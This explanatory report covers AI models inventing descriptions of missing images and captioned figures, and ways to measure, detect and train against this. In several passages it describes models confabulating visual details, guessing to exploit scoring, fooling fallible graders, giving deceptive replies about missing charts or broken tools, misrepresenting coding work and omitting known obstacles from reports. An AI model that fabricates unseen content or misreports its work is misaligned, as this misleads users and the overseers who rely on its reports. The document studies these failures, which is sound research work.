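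A text-only model can therefore answer as though it has a picture even when nobody asks it to pretend. The gpt-oss replies show that a model could decline despite being asked for a short answer. But the test had only two questions and one or two replies from each model, too few to show how common either behaviour is. Picking an option also requires much less invention than describing a scene. The clearest invented description came from a multimodal model, Claude Opus 4.1, which chose "the street" and added buildings, trees and a road. Claude Sonnet 4, a multimodal model from the same company, asked for the image both times.

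### An experiment with obscure captions

To find out how names and cues affect replies to captions, researchers could vary both in the same experiment. They would start with the Skarrow Farm caption and make a second version that differs only in the name:

> Fig. 3. Lime kiln at Chatsworth, seen from the north-east, after the 1911 repairs.

This caption is also made up, but Chatsworth is a famous English country estate. Each version would appear with three different cues, each followed by "What does the figure show?"

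| Cue | Line before the caption | What earlier results suggest |
|---|---|---|
| None | No line | Replies vary between models, so the name has the most room to matter |
| Presence cue | Number of attachments: 1 | Many models invent nearly every time, whatever the name |
| Absence cue | Number of attachments: 0 | Capable models mostly decline or make it clear that they are guessing |

The presence and absence cues differ by a single digit. This avoids the main weakness of the guessing experiment, where the absence cue came with requests to guess and to give reasons. A count of zero may be too subtle for some models, so researchers could also try "The figure is missing".

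For each cue, the effect of the name would be:

name effect = mirage rate with the familiar name − mirage rate with the obscure name

If familiar names make models more willing to answer, as the research on known-entity signals suggests, this number should be positive when there is no cue. With a presence cue, it might be close to zero because the mirage rate is already near 100% for both names, so a small effect there wouldn't mean that names don't matter. A version with no name, such as "Lime kiln, seen from the north-east", would help show whether an obscure name discourages invention or a famous one encourages it.

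The Phantom-0 judge wouldn't work well here. A model might reply, "The figure shows a lime kiln at Skarrow Farm, seen from the north-east". This contains no doubt and doesn't mention the missing figure, so the judge would count it as a mirage, yet it only repeats the caption. A better judge would see the caption as well and sort replies into four groups:

- those that decline or say what is missing
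- those that state only what the caption and general knowledge support
- those that add picture-only details but make it clear that they are imagined
- those that state picture-only details as fact.

Only the last group would contain confabulations such as the two workmen. People would need to check a sample of the judge's decisions, particularly for Chatsworth, where a detail that looks invented might come from text about the estate in the model's training data.

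The experiment should include both text-only and multimodal models. The multimodal models should also receive some captions with their real figures attached, to check that the models that rarely invent descriptions aren't declining every time.

The comparison needs many captions, because a model might happen to know a lot about the subject of any one of them, such as lime kilns. Detecting a difference between mirage rates of 60% and 50% with 80% reliability takes about 400 captions for each combination of name and cue. With two names and three cues, that comes to 2,400 prompts per model. Testing whether an absence cue changes the name effect by 10 percentage points would take about twice as many.

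## Telling an invented description from one that rests on an image

A description of Fig. 3 that mentions two workmen is grounded only if the model would have written something else about a picture without them. The direct test is to swap the picture, keep the caption and question the same, and compare the answers. A model's output is partly random, so a single pair of answers proves little, and the test needs to measure whether the probabilities of the possible answers change.

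Ahmed and colleagues turn this test into a number, the grounding of a model:

G = average of KL( p(· | q, v) ‖ p(· | q, v′) )

- q is a question, and v and v′ are two images drawn independently from those that go with it.
- p(· | q, v) is the full set of probabilities that the model gives to possible answers when it receives image v.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For each answer a, one multiplies p(a | q, v) by ln[p(a | q, v) / p(a | q, v′)], then adds up the results. The total is zero if the two sets are identical and positive otherwise.

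Suppose Fig. 3 could be either of two equally likely photographs, one with workmen and one without. A model reports workmen 90% of the time for one photograph and 10% of the time for the other. The divergence is 0.8 × ln 9, or about 1.76. Two independent draws produce the same photograph half the time, and the divergence is then zero, so G is about 0.88.

A text-only model always scores zero on G, however accurate its answers are. It cannot take an image as input, so p(a | q, v) and p(a | q, v′) are equal for every answer, their ratio is 1, and ln 1 is 0. Ahmed and colleagues also prove the converse, that if G is zero, the model's answers do not depend on the image.

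A positive score does not show that every detail comes from the image. A model could identify the workmen from the picture and still invent the shovel, so each detail needs its own swap. The formula also compares only images that go with the question, so a model with a high score might still invent a description when it is given no image.

Removing the picture is easier than swapping it, but the result is harder to interpret. If the model then declines to describe it, the model has responded to the missing picture, but its earlier description may still have relied little on the picture. If it gives the same description, the picture may have shown what the model would have guessed without it. A swap can fail for a similar reason. Many pictures of lime kilns show an arch, so the new picture may also match the model's guess.

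### What a reply cannot show by itself

A reader often has only the text from which to judge whether a description rests on an image. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the visual descriptions that models wrote with and without images. Detail does not show that a model had an image, because the invented descriptions included exact expiry dates and locations. A visible chain of reasoning does not show it either. When a model had no image, its reasoning often described a picture that would lead to the chosen answer, without mentioning any shortcut in the question that might have produced that answer.

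The easier an answer is to guess, the weaker the evidence that a model which gets it right has used an image. Ahmed and colleagues tested five models without images. At least one model was right on 61% of the multiple-choice questions, below the 70% expected if all five had guessed independently at random. On open-ended questions, which are much harder to get right by luck, the share was 18%.

The average accuracy of these models shows how much the subject matters:

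| Questions about | Correct without the image | Correct with the image |
|---|---|---|
| Scanned documents | 12% | 89% |
| Expert-level medical cases | 41% | 43% |

A correct answer about a scanned document is therefore good evidence that the model read it, but a correct answer to one of the medical questions is almost no evidence that the model saw the image. A correct report of an arch in Fig. 3 is closer to the medical case. If the kiln had a date other than 1911 carved above the arch and the model copied it correctly, that would be much stronger evidence.

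### Looking inside the model

A model might also ignore a picture that it has received. *Mirage Probes* looks for signs of this in the model's internal activity. The researchers asked each question with its image and again without it. They also had GPT-4o mini reword each question in four ways that kept its meaning. They then labelled each reply written with the image:

- **Mirage-like:** without the image, the model gave the same answer in much the same words. The word counts of the two replies had to have a cosine similarity above 0.7, where 1 means the same words in the same proportions.
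- **Not mirage-like:** without the image, the model expressed uncertainty or stated that it couldn't answer. The researchers detected this by searching for set phrases.
- **Ambiguous:** without the image, the model invented an answer, but a different one. The researchers left these replies out.

When the five versions of a question produced replies of both of the first two types, the researchers kept one of each as a matched pair. Both replies in a pair concerned the same picture and nearly the same question, so a classifier couldn't separate them by topic. The researchers dropped one of their three models, GLM-4.6-flash, because so few of its replies mentioned that the image was missing, which left Ovis2.5-2B and the much larger Qwen3-VL-32B.

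A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from a model's internal activity. Here the label is whether a reply was mirage-like. The table shows how often classifiers trained on matched pairs were right. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| What the classifier received | Ovis, radiology | Ovis, all questions | Qwen, radiology | Qwen, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity with the image (linear probe) | 75% | 72% | 72% | 61% |
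| Activity with the image minus activity without it | 97% | 92% | 96% | 77% |
| Only the words of the reply | 62% | 65% | 59% | 52% |

The activity in the first two rows comes from the residual stream, the main channel that carries information from layer to layer. More complex probes did little better than linear ones. The word-based classifier did worse, which suggests that the probes pick up more than vocabulary. Matching was important for this comparison, since on unmatched replies to Qwen's radiology questions, the word-based classifier reached 77% and the linear probe only 61%.

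Whether a reply counted as mirage-like depended on what the model did without the image, and the probe that scored 96–97% received activity from that run. It may have detected little more than the model declining there. The linear probe did not receive that activity, so its 72–75% is better evidence that the model's internal activity differs when a reply ignores the picture.

All the probes rely on imperfect labels. If a model reads a photograph correctly and its guess without the photograph happens to match, the reply is labelled mirage-like even though it was based on the photograph. The researchers also rejected two other labelling schemes because the probes did worse with them, which favours labels that are easy to predict. Some samples were tiny, with 18 matched replies for Ovis on one set of medical questions.

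### One kind of mirage or two

The probes worked best on radiology questions. The researchers take this as a sign that models use both proposed mechanisms, answering from the wording and answering from false visual content, because a mix of the two would make a single probe less accurate. On this account, radiology mirages would come mostly from false visual content.

The researchers support this in two ways. They had GPT-5 mini judge whether a person would need the image to answer each question. It judged the image necessary for 98% of the radiology questions that led to mirages, compared with 58% and 50% in the other two collections. They also used PHI, their index of how much the question alone raises the probability of the correct answer. For Ovis, mirages were more common on radiology questions with a low PHI (a correlation of −0.36). The correlation was −0.23 for general exam questions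 and 0.14 for medical ones.

This evidence is indirect, because the three collections differ in many ways, including the length and format of their questions. Probes trained only on exam questions that a person would need the image to answer did no better, although we might expect them to if the hypothesis were right. Nobody has yet altered the supposed false image inside a model to see whether the answer changes.

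A model can also answer radiology questions without an image by giving a default answer. Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, gave MedGemma, a medical multimodal model, black images with 128 yes-or-no questions from the same radiology collection. It answered "no" 81 times, "yes" 32 times and declined 15 times, although half of the correct answers were "yes". The default seems to depend partly on layout. On a separate sample with the real images attached, 66% of the answers were "no" with the options in their original order, but 78% were "yes" when the researchers reversed the order. A model can answer this way without imagining a scan, though these results come from only one model.

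### Checking the picture before the model answers

Instead of studying the answer, a system can check whether the picture fits the question. Miah and colleagues do this with CLIP, a separate model that places pictures and texts in a shared space, where a small angle between them means a good match. CLIP divides the picture into patches and processes them in layers. At each layer, the method finds the ten patches that best match the question and averages their similarity to it. It then combines four numbers:

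score = 0.50 × final match + 0.25 × late match + 0.15 × gain + 0.10 × slope

The final match compares the whole picture with the question. The late match is the average patch similarity in the second half of the layers. The gain is that average minus the average in the first half, and the slope is the trend across all layers. If the picture contains what the question asks about, some patches should match the question better and better through the layers.

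The researchers tested this method on 19,004 pairs of questions and pictures, split equally between the right picture, a wrong picture from the same field, a picture from another field, and a black picture. The method correctly sorted 83.5% of the pairs into related, unrelated and blank, but accepted 10% of the wrong and black pictures. Adding a check for blank images, a rough sorting by subject and the model's own judgement of the picture raised accuracy to 84–88%, depending on the model. The expanded method accepted 8–10% of the wrong and black pictures.

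The score was worse at separating right pictures from wrong ones when the wrong picture came from the same field (AUROC 0.74) than when it came from another field (0.91). For one collection of chest X-rays, the AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing. This check would probably reject a chest X-ray labelled as Fig. 3, but it might accept a photograph of another kiln. The layer-by-layer numbers add little, since the final match alone did about as well as the combined score.

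Ahmed and colleagues compared several such checks on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A plain match score from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, reached an AUROC of 0.92. The released code for *Mirage Probes*, which needs access to Qwen's internal activity, reached 0.90.

Neither check shows that the model used a picture it was right to accept. If Fig. 3 never arrived, a program can detect this by counting the attached files.

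### Pictures that lose their detail

Hao and Floresca tested how MedGemma responds to images that are degraded but not missing. They started with medical images that it had answered questions about correctly and with little uncertainty, then added noise or blur in steps until each image was black. At each step they asked the question both with and without an option to decline, and the figures here come from the version with that option. They also screened two other models, but these gave nearly the same response to almost everything, so the results below are for MedGemma alone.

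For each type of image, they found the first step at which confident correct answers became no more common than a fixed answer would achieve. They then counted how often the model still answered:

| Images | Still answered, with noise | Still answered, with blur |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 100% | 100% |
| Radiology | 84% | 87% |
| Retinas | 65% | 16% |

Hao and Floresca call all of these answers mirages, but some may have been based on the image, because a noisy image still contains information. In radiology, 67% of the replies at that step were still correct under noise. Black images remove this doubt, and MedGemma gave the same diagnosis for all 346 skin lesions when the images were black. It declined to answer for all 256 black retina images, but never declined after the researchers moved the option to decline to another place in the list, so its refusals may not have reflected good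 judgement.

In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, heavily blurring the images reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 45% to 23%, but the share of questions it declined to answer rose only from 10% to 27%.

Low uncertainty was not a reliable sign that an answer rested on evidence either. After that step, 78% of MedGemma's wrong answers about blurred skin lesions still had low uncertainty by the researchers' measure. If these results carry over to a badly scanned Fig. 3, a model may describe the yard in the same confident tone whether or not the scan shows it.

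### Asking a text-only model several times

A text-only model given only a caption has no image to draw on, so no test is needed to show that its description doesn't rest on one. The statements in its reply can still be sorted into those the caption entails, those general knowledge supports, and those only the picture could confirm. A user can do much of this by hand, but may not know enough about lime kilns, for example, to tell whether general knowledge supports a statement that the kiln has an arch.

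Repeated sampling can help with this. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, ask a model the same question several times and group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other. In its simplest form, the measure is:

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here c is a group of answers with the same meaning, p(c) is its share of all the answers, and Σ is a sum over the groups. The result is zero if every answer means the same thing. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give ln 10, or about 2.3.

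A whole description contains many claims, and a second attempt may simply mention different things. So for longer texts, the researchers have a language model split the text into single claims and write questions that each claim would answer. The original model then answers each question afresh. For the Skarrow Farm reply, the results might look like this, with ten made-up answers to each question:

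| Question | Ten answers | Semantic entropy | What supports the usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| From which side does Fig. 3 show the kiln? | North-east (10) | 0 | The caption |
| What is at the base of the kiln? | An arched opening (10) | 0 | General knowledge |
| What is the kiln made of? | Stone (9), brick (1) | 0.33 | General knowledge, though weaker |
| What colour is the masonry around the arch? | Paler than the rest (7), the same (3) | 0.61 | Nothing |
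| Who, if anyone, is beside the kiln? | Two workmen (4), nobody (3), one man (2), a family (1) | 1.28 | Nothing |
| What kind of picture is it? | A photograph (10) | 0 | Nothing |

The wording of the questions matters. "What are the workmen holding?" presupposes workmen, so it would produce agreement that they exist.

The method flags the workmen, but it gives "a photograph" the same score as a fact stated in the caption. Farquhar and colleagues would expect this, because they define confabulations as answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant things such as the random seed. An invention that appears every time falls outside that definition, though it is still an invented detail stated as fact.

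On questions with known answers, semantic entropy predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks. It was much weaker at detecting that a multimodal model had a wrong or black picture, with an AUROC of about 0.60 in studies by Miah and colleagues and by Ahmed and colleagues, though the two teams overlap and used the same model. Miah and colleagues point out that the fault is in the input, so comparing outputs cannot recover the missing evidence. A model may also answer more consistently about a picture it never received than about a real one that is hard to read.

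One can also reword the question between attempts. Kim and colleagues call an error a semantic illusion if at least one rewording corrects it. But rewording can't tell a model what Fig. 3 shows, and in the test by Miah and colleagues, consistency across rewordings scored only 0.55.

### Why agreement does not prove truth

Models also repeat mistakes about ordinary facts. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected wrong answers that a model gave with the same meaning in all 15 extra samples. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36–0.54 on these errors, compared with 0.82–0.92 on errors that varied. This is almost true by definition, because an answer that never changes has zero entropy whether it is right or wrong. More worryingly, larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones.

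How often models repeat the same false answer depends on the model and the questions. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that about 12% of the false answers LLaMA3-8B gave on one set of questions were identical in all ten runs. According to *Semantic Energy* (2025), in some datasets nearly half of the answers that models repeated with the same meaning were wrong.

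Agreement between samples is even less trustworthy for details that only the picture could supply. Sampling measures how strongly the model favors an answer, and it may strongly favor a stereotype. Printed reports contain many photographs of buildings, so a model may write "photograph" every time even if Fig. 3 is a surveyor's drawing. Disagreement between samples doesn't prove that a detail is false either. If the figure does show two workmen, four of the ten answers in the table were right by luck.

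A second model can catch some repeated errors. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had repeated one. Those questions have factual answers that one model may know when another does not, but no text-only model can know what an undescribed picture shows.

Researchers dispute how similar models' answers to open-ended requests are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that models repeat themselves and give answers that resemble one another's. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) measured the similarity of answers to the same prompt on a scale with a maximum of 1. The average was 0.86 for answers from the same model, 0.75 for different models and 0.66 for different people.

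*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that answers to the same prompt look similar partly because they share a topic. Between 20% and 32% of answer pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, the threshold the 2025 paper used for convergence. The 2026 paper does not settle whether the effect is real. For Fig. 3, asking a second model would probably add some variety, but if both models answer "a photograph", their agreement is still weak evidence.

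### Changing the name in the caption

With a text-only model there is no image to swap, but a user can change the caption's wording and see which details of the description change with it. This applies the same logic as the image swap, but its effectiveness for captions is an inference.

| Change to the caption | Details that should change if they come from those words |
|---|---|
| "Skarrow Farm" becomes "Hembrook Farm", also made up | Anything specific to the place |
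| "After the 1911 repairs" disappears | The paler masonry |
| "Lime kiln" becomes "dovecote" | The arch at the base and perhaps the shovel |

The name is the most useful part of the caption to change, because the model would need it to recall anything it had learned about Skarrow Farm in particular. If workmen appear equally often with both names, the model is probably taking them from the rest of the caption. Replies vary even when the caption stays the same, so the user has to compare rates rather than single replies. With 20 replies to each version, a difference of less than about 30 percentage points could easily be chance.

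A detail may change with the name because of how the name sounds, even if the model knows nothing about the place. "Skarrow" sounds like a place in northern England, so a model might add bare hills and dry-stone walls that it would leave out for Hembrook. Similarly, in Vohra's experiment, changing the patient's age changed the diagnosis of a scan that didn't exist. Testing several replacement names that also sound northern would help to separate the effect of the sound from knowledge of the place. These names should be as obscure as the original, because a famous name could trigger the known-entity signal and change whether the model answers at all.

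If a detail that would normally come only from seeing the picture appears in most replies about Skarrow Farm but in none about similar names, it would be worth following up. The description still wouldn't be based on the image, but the model might have learned the detail from a text about the figure, and the user could search for that text.

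## How training makes models more or less likely to invent

Developers can train a model to guess at a missing figure or to report that it is missing, and ordinary training can unintentionally encourage guessing. Nearly all tests of this used multimodal models and questions about pictures, so applying their results to captions is an inference.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the guessing in finished models to tests that give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, includes results for two small reasoning models that illustrate the effect. Both models answered SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without web access. The last two columns show their results graded in two ways.

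| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score if wrong answers cost nothing | Score if a wrong answer costs a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |

o4-mini scores slightly higher under the usual grading, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers, so a developer who chooses between models by that score favours the one that guesses.

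Suppose more generally that a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs k points and declining earns nothing. If a model has a probability c of being right, answering earns on average:

expected score = c − k(1 − c)

This is above zero only when c is greater than k/(1 + k).

| Cost of a wrong answer (k) | Answering pays when the model is more than |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% sure |
| 1 | 50% sure |
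| 3 | 75% sure |
| 9 | 90% sure |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, even a random guess at Adam Kalai's birthday is worth making, because it has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. The same guess loses 0.99 points on average if a wrong answer is penalized by one point. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the penalty in the instructions to make clear how confident a model should be before answering. The net score in *AA-Omniscience* works like a one-point penalty.

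Penalizing wrong answers does less to prevent invented image descriptions than invented birthdays. Suppose a grader checks each statement about Fig. 3 against the real figure and gives one point for each correct one. From the caption alone, the model is 40% sure that there are two workmen and 95% sure that the figure is a photograph. With a one-point penalty for a wrong answer, saying that there are two workmen loses 0.2 points on average. Even with a nine-point penalty, saying that the figure is a photograph gains 0.5 points on average. The penalty discourages weak guesses, but it doesn't teach the model to treat a strong guess differently from something it can see.

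In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's replies, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI warns that models may learn to be overconfident or to trick fallible graders, even when their own reasoning shows uncertainty, because successful attempts earn a high reward. A grader without Fig. 3 is fallible because it has no grounds for marking down a reply that describes the workmen.

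### What a model loses by ignoring the picture

Multimodal models also learn from examples that each contain a picture, a question and an answer. The training loss for an example is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the answer. In their Proposition 1, Ahmed and colleagues prove how much a model loses on average by ignoring the picture:

L(text) − L(best) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

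- L(best) is the lowest average loss that any model could reach.
- L(text) is the lowest average loss for a model whose answers don't depend on the picture.
- H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer A for someone who knows only the question Q.
- H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who also has the picture V.
- I(A; V | Q) is the information that the picture adds once the question is known.

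A model's average loss is lowest when its probabilities match the true ones, and that minimum equals the remaining uncertainty. The minimum is H(A | Q, V) with the picture and H(A | Q) without it. The difference is I(A; V | Q) by definition.

Here is how this might work for yes-or-no questions about photographs of kilns. The percentages are made up, and each question can be answered with certainty from its photograph.

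| Question | Photographs for which the answer is yes | Loss from ignoring the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an opening at the base? | 99% | 0.06 |
| Is the opening arched? | 90% | 0.33 |
| Is anyone standing beside the kiln? | 50% | 0.69 |

On the first question, a model that ignores the photograph and gives "yes" a probability of 99% has almost no training loss, so training does little to teach it to use the photograph, and adding more questions of the same kind wouldn't change that.

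The picture-reading model still has the lower loss whenever the picture adds any information, so the proposition shows only that the pressure to use pictures can be weak, not that training ends with a model that ignores them. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on the starting point, because the language part of the model has already learned to predict answers from text, which leaves few errors for the visual part to learn from.

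Fine-tuning on real pictures can make invention much more common. When the same researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on questions paired with the right pictures, its accuracy rose from 49% to 56%. But it also treated 96% of blank and wrong pictures as if they supported the question, up from 45% before fine-tuning.

The style of the training answers may explain part of this increase. In an example from a related training run, the original model begins a reply with "The image shows three bottles of beer", while the fine-tuned model answers "beer". Telling the original model to answer directly had a similar effect without any training, raising its mirage rate to 90%. The fine-tuning may have taught the model to answer briefly regardless of the picture it received.

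A text-only model is always in the same position as a model that ignores the picture. When a web page in its training text has a caption followed by a description of the figure, the model reaches its lowest loss by predicting the details that usually follow such captions. The loss measures how well the model predicts that description and doesn't penalise it for describing a figure it doesn't have.

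### Rewarding a model for admitting what is missing

For GPT-5, OpenAI tried to reverse this incentive. It gave the model tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some were coding tasks with obstacles the model couldn't remove, such as missing network access. In others, OpenAI switched off the model's tools or made them return errors. It also removed important content from some users' requests, because earlier models had invented answers to questions about missing images.

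OpenAI then compared the reasoning version of GPT-5 with its predecessor, o3. One test used CharXiv, a collection of questions about charts from scientific papers, with the charts removed. Another used AbstentionBench, by Kirichenko and colleagues, which includes questions that are underspecified, badly posed or impossible to answer.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| CharXiv without the charts: deceptive replies | 87% | 9% |
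| Broken browsing tools: deceptive replies | 61% | 11% |
| Coding tasks: deceptive replies | 47% | 17% |
| AbstentionBench: abstained when it should have | 44% | 53% |

OpenAI counts a reply as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. This doesn't require any intention to mislead.

GPT-5 improved most over o3 on missing charts, which closely resemble the training requests from which OpenAI had removed content. On AbstentionBench, whose questions are more varied, GPT-5 still failed to abstain in almost half the cases where it should have. This suggests that the model learned to recognise particular kinds of missing input more than it learned to admit ignorance in general. But OpenAI changed many things between o3 and GPT-5, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from this training.

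Both models had also been trained to reason at length before answering, so comparing them can't show whether that training makes a model better or worse at abstaining. The 87% for o3 does show that a model can reason well and still answer nearly every question about a chart it never received. If training rewards only right answers, a model can use its reasoning to build a plausible guess as easily as to notice that the chart is missing.

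### The reversal in GPT-5.2

Four months later, most of this improvement had disappeared. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, reports how often the reasoning versions of two models attempted an answer to CharXiv questions without the charts:

| Output requirements | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, such as "Only output an integer" | 34.3% | 88.8% | 54.5 points |
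| Lenient | 34.1% | 54% | 19.9 points |

According to OpenAI, the strict prompts created a conflict between following the instructions and abstaining, and GPT-5.2 prioritized the instructions. A model that must answer with only an integer can't say that the chart is missing. OpenAI acknowledges that this explains only part of the change. Lenient requirements greatly reduced the conflict, but GPT-5.2 still attempted an answer considerably more often than GPT-5.1.

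A strict format doesn't force a model to invent. GPT-5.1 attempted an answer equally often with both kinds of prompt, so in about two thirds of cases it must have broken the format or otherwise avoided answering. GPT-5.2 may have been worse at avoiding an answer because it was better at following instructions, which developers deliberately train for.

The rise from 9% for GPT-5 to 34% for GPT-5.1 could come from the model, the measure or both. OpenAI put both results under the heading of deception, but the 9% is the share of replies it classified as deceptive, while the later test measured whether the model attempted an answer. A model that replies "I can't see the chart, but the value is probably 12" has attempted an answer without deceiving anyone. The later results include no figure for GPT-5, so the two models can't be compared on that measure.

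Other kinds of deception moved in different directions between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The share of deceptive replies fell from 7.7% to 1.6% in real ChatGPT conversations, hardly changed when browsing tools were broken, and rose from 17.6% to 25.6% in coding tasks. A model can evidently become more honest in everyday use while becoming more willing to answer questions about missing pictures. Such questions are probably a small part of everyday use, so a change in how the model answers them would barely affect the average.

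The same conflict over format can arise when a model is given a caption. Suppose a publisher uses a program to write alt text, the short descriptions that screen readers read aloud to blind people. The program sends each caption and figure to a model with the instruction "Output only the description". If Fig. 3 doesn't reach the model, a model like GPT-5.2 may invent a description of two workmen. The publisher could reduce this risk by allowing a second output, such as "NO IMAGE", so that the model can follow the instructions and still report the problem.

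### OpenAI's later models

OpenAI has since emphasised other tests, which makes the trend harder to follow. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates deception rates by having the model write new replies to conversations typical of ChatGPT use. These rates aren't comparable with the CharXiv results.

In a health test more relevant to missing input, GPT-5.4 asked for much less context than GPT-5.2, and OpenAI lists "poorer context-seeking when information may be missing" among its main weaknesses. The same change made its answers more precise when it already had enough context. In the tests by Miah and colleagues, GPT-5.4 produced far more mirages when told to answer directly than when allowed to decline, which suggests that the conflict over format persisted.

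OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports higher rates than GPT-5.4 for some kinds of deception and lower rates for others. Fabricated facts seemed to become more common, although OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from the test conversations led to false alarms.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that more closely resembles the case of a missing figure. The model receives a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. OpenAI counts how often the final reply fails to acknowledge this. With both models at their highest reasoning setting, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge the missing tool ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often. OpenAI ran the tests without the standing instructions its products use to discourage such behaviour, so these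 ratios mainly reflect training.

The next release reversed some of this progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's finding that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left known obstacles out of their reports. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) gives a missing file as an example of such an obstacle and reports that extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. An agent that doesn't mention a file it knows is missing isn't necessarily inventing the contents, but its report misleads the reader in much the same way as a description of a lost figure misleads the historian who receives it.

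### Training on blank and wrong pictures

OpenAI publishes few details of its training. Ahmed and colleagues fully describe their two-stage training method, TIDE, which they tested on ten open multimodal models.

The first stage teaches the model to match questions with pictures. For each question, the model receives five candidates, of which one is right. It computes a similarity s between the question and each candidate, and training lowers this loss:

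loss = −log [ exp(s₀/0.2) / Σ exp(sₖ/0.2) ]

Here s₀ is the similarity of the right candidate, and the sum runs over all five. If all five are equally similar, the loss is log 5, or about 1.61. If the right one has a similarity of 0.6 and the others 0.2, the loss falls to about 0.43. This stage doesn't involve any answers and changes only the projector, which converts the visual encoder's output into a form that the language part of the model can use.

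The second stage teaches the model when to decline. Each of 3,000 training questions appears with four kinds of picture:

| Picture | Reply that the model learns |
|---|---|
| The right picture | The answer |
| A black image | That it can't answer because the image is blank |
| A wrong picture from the same field, such as another patient's X-ray | That the image doesn't show what the question asks about |
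| A picture from another field | The same |

This stage trains a small set of added weights in the language part of the model and leaves the rest unchanged.

The researchers trained 15 versions of the ten models, repeating the training for some of them with different random seeds. They tested these on 1,000 new questions. Before training, the models treated 45.0–88.2% of the blank and wrong pictures as if they supported the question. Afterwards, the range was 2.9–18.1%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average over four training runs was:

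| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mirages on black images | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Mirages on pictures from another field | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Mirages on wrong pictures from the same field | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right pictures for which the model declined | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The model learned to recognise a black image almost perfectly, but it often accepted another patient's scan. In the Skarrow Farm case, it would probably decline to answer if shown a black rectangle, but it might describe a photograph of a different kiln as if it were Fig. 3.

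GPT-5.5 judged these replies using written captions of the pictures the models had received. In an earlier sample, people agreed with about 60% of this judge's mirage labels, so the rates before and after training are probably both too high. A human check did not change the ranking of the tested versions.

The training also worked on unfamiliar material. When the researchers left one subject out of the second stage, the mirage rate for that subject still fell below the original model's in every run. On MMStar, a separate collection of questions, Qwen's mirage rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2%, while accuracy stayed at about 56–57%. The trained model did no better than the original on HallusionBench, which tests for errors about pictures that are present, so learning to notice a wrong or blank picture evidently didn't help it read the right one more accurately.

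Larger models invented less often before the training, but they still needed it. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, the original rate was 45% for the 7-billion-parameter model, 39% for the 32-billion and 28% for the 72-billion. The training lowered the rate to about 10% for the two larger models.

### Which training examples mattered

Ahmed and colleagues repeated the second stage on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different sets of examples. They tested each version on 500 questions they had set aside for such comparisons.

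| Training examples | Mirages on all blank and wrong pictures | Mirages on black images only | Declined with the right picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45% | 72% | 2% |
| Right pictures only | 96% | 100% | 0% |
| Right pictures and black images | 61% | 0% | 0% |
| Right pictures and both kinds of wrong picture | 13% | 22% | 26% |
| All four kinds | 6% | 0% | 22% |
| Right pictures, with some questions that can't be answered | 77% | 91% | 0.4% |

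The last row tests general refusal training, in which the model learned to decline unanswerable questions but always saw the right picture. It still produced more mirages than the original model. Training it to reject false claims about a right picture did little better, with a mirage rate of 74%. To learn to decline when the picture was wrong or blank, the model needed examples of those cases. Across three training runs, general refusal training left the mirage rate at 77–81%, while training on all four kinds of picture lowered it to 4–13%.

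Training worked as well with wrong pictures chosen at random as with carefully chosen ones, and using a single wording for every refusal worked as well as using two.

The first stage also contributed less than the theory behind it suggests. On its own, it raised Qwen's mirage rate from 45% to 73%, and adding it before the second stage left the result about the same. The researchers prove that a model that ignores pictures can't be optimal under a related loss, which measures how much each picture raises the probability of the right answer. But when they trained with that loss as a check, the mirage rate stayed near its original level. They explain that the term for the missing image is the same for every candidate and cancels out, so the model can't learn from this loss what to do without an image.

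Later training can undo what a model has learned about declining. When the researchers ran the two stages in reverse order on Qwen, it lost its ability to decline when given wrong pictures, and its rate ended at 51–58%, higher than the original model's. Reversing the order doesn't always do this, as five of the other trained versions did better that way. But the Qwen result means developers need to repeat the test after each round of training, as the results for GPT-5.2 also suggest.

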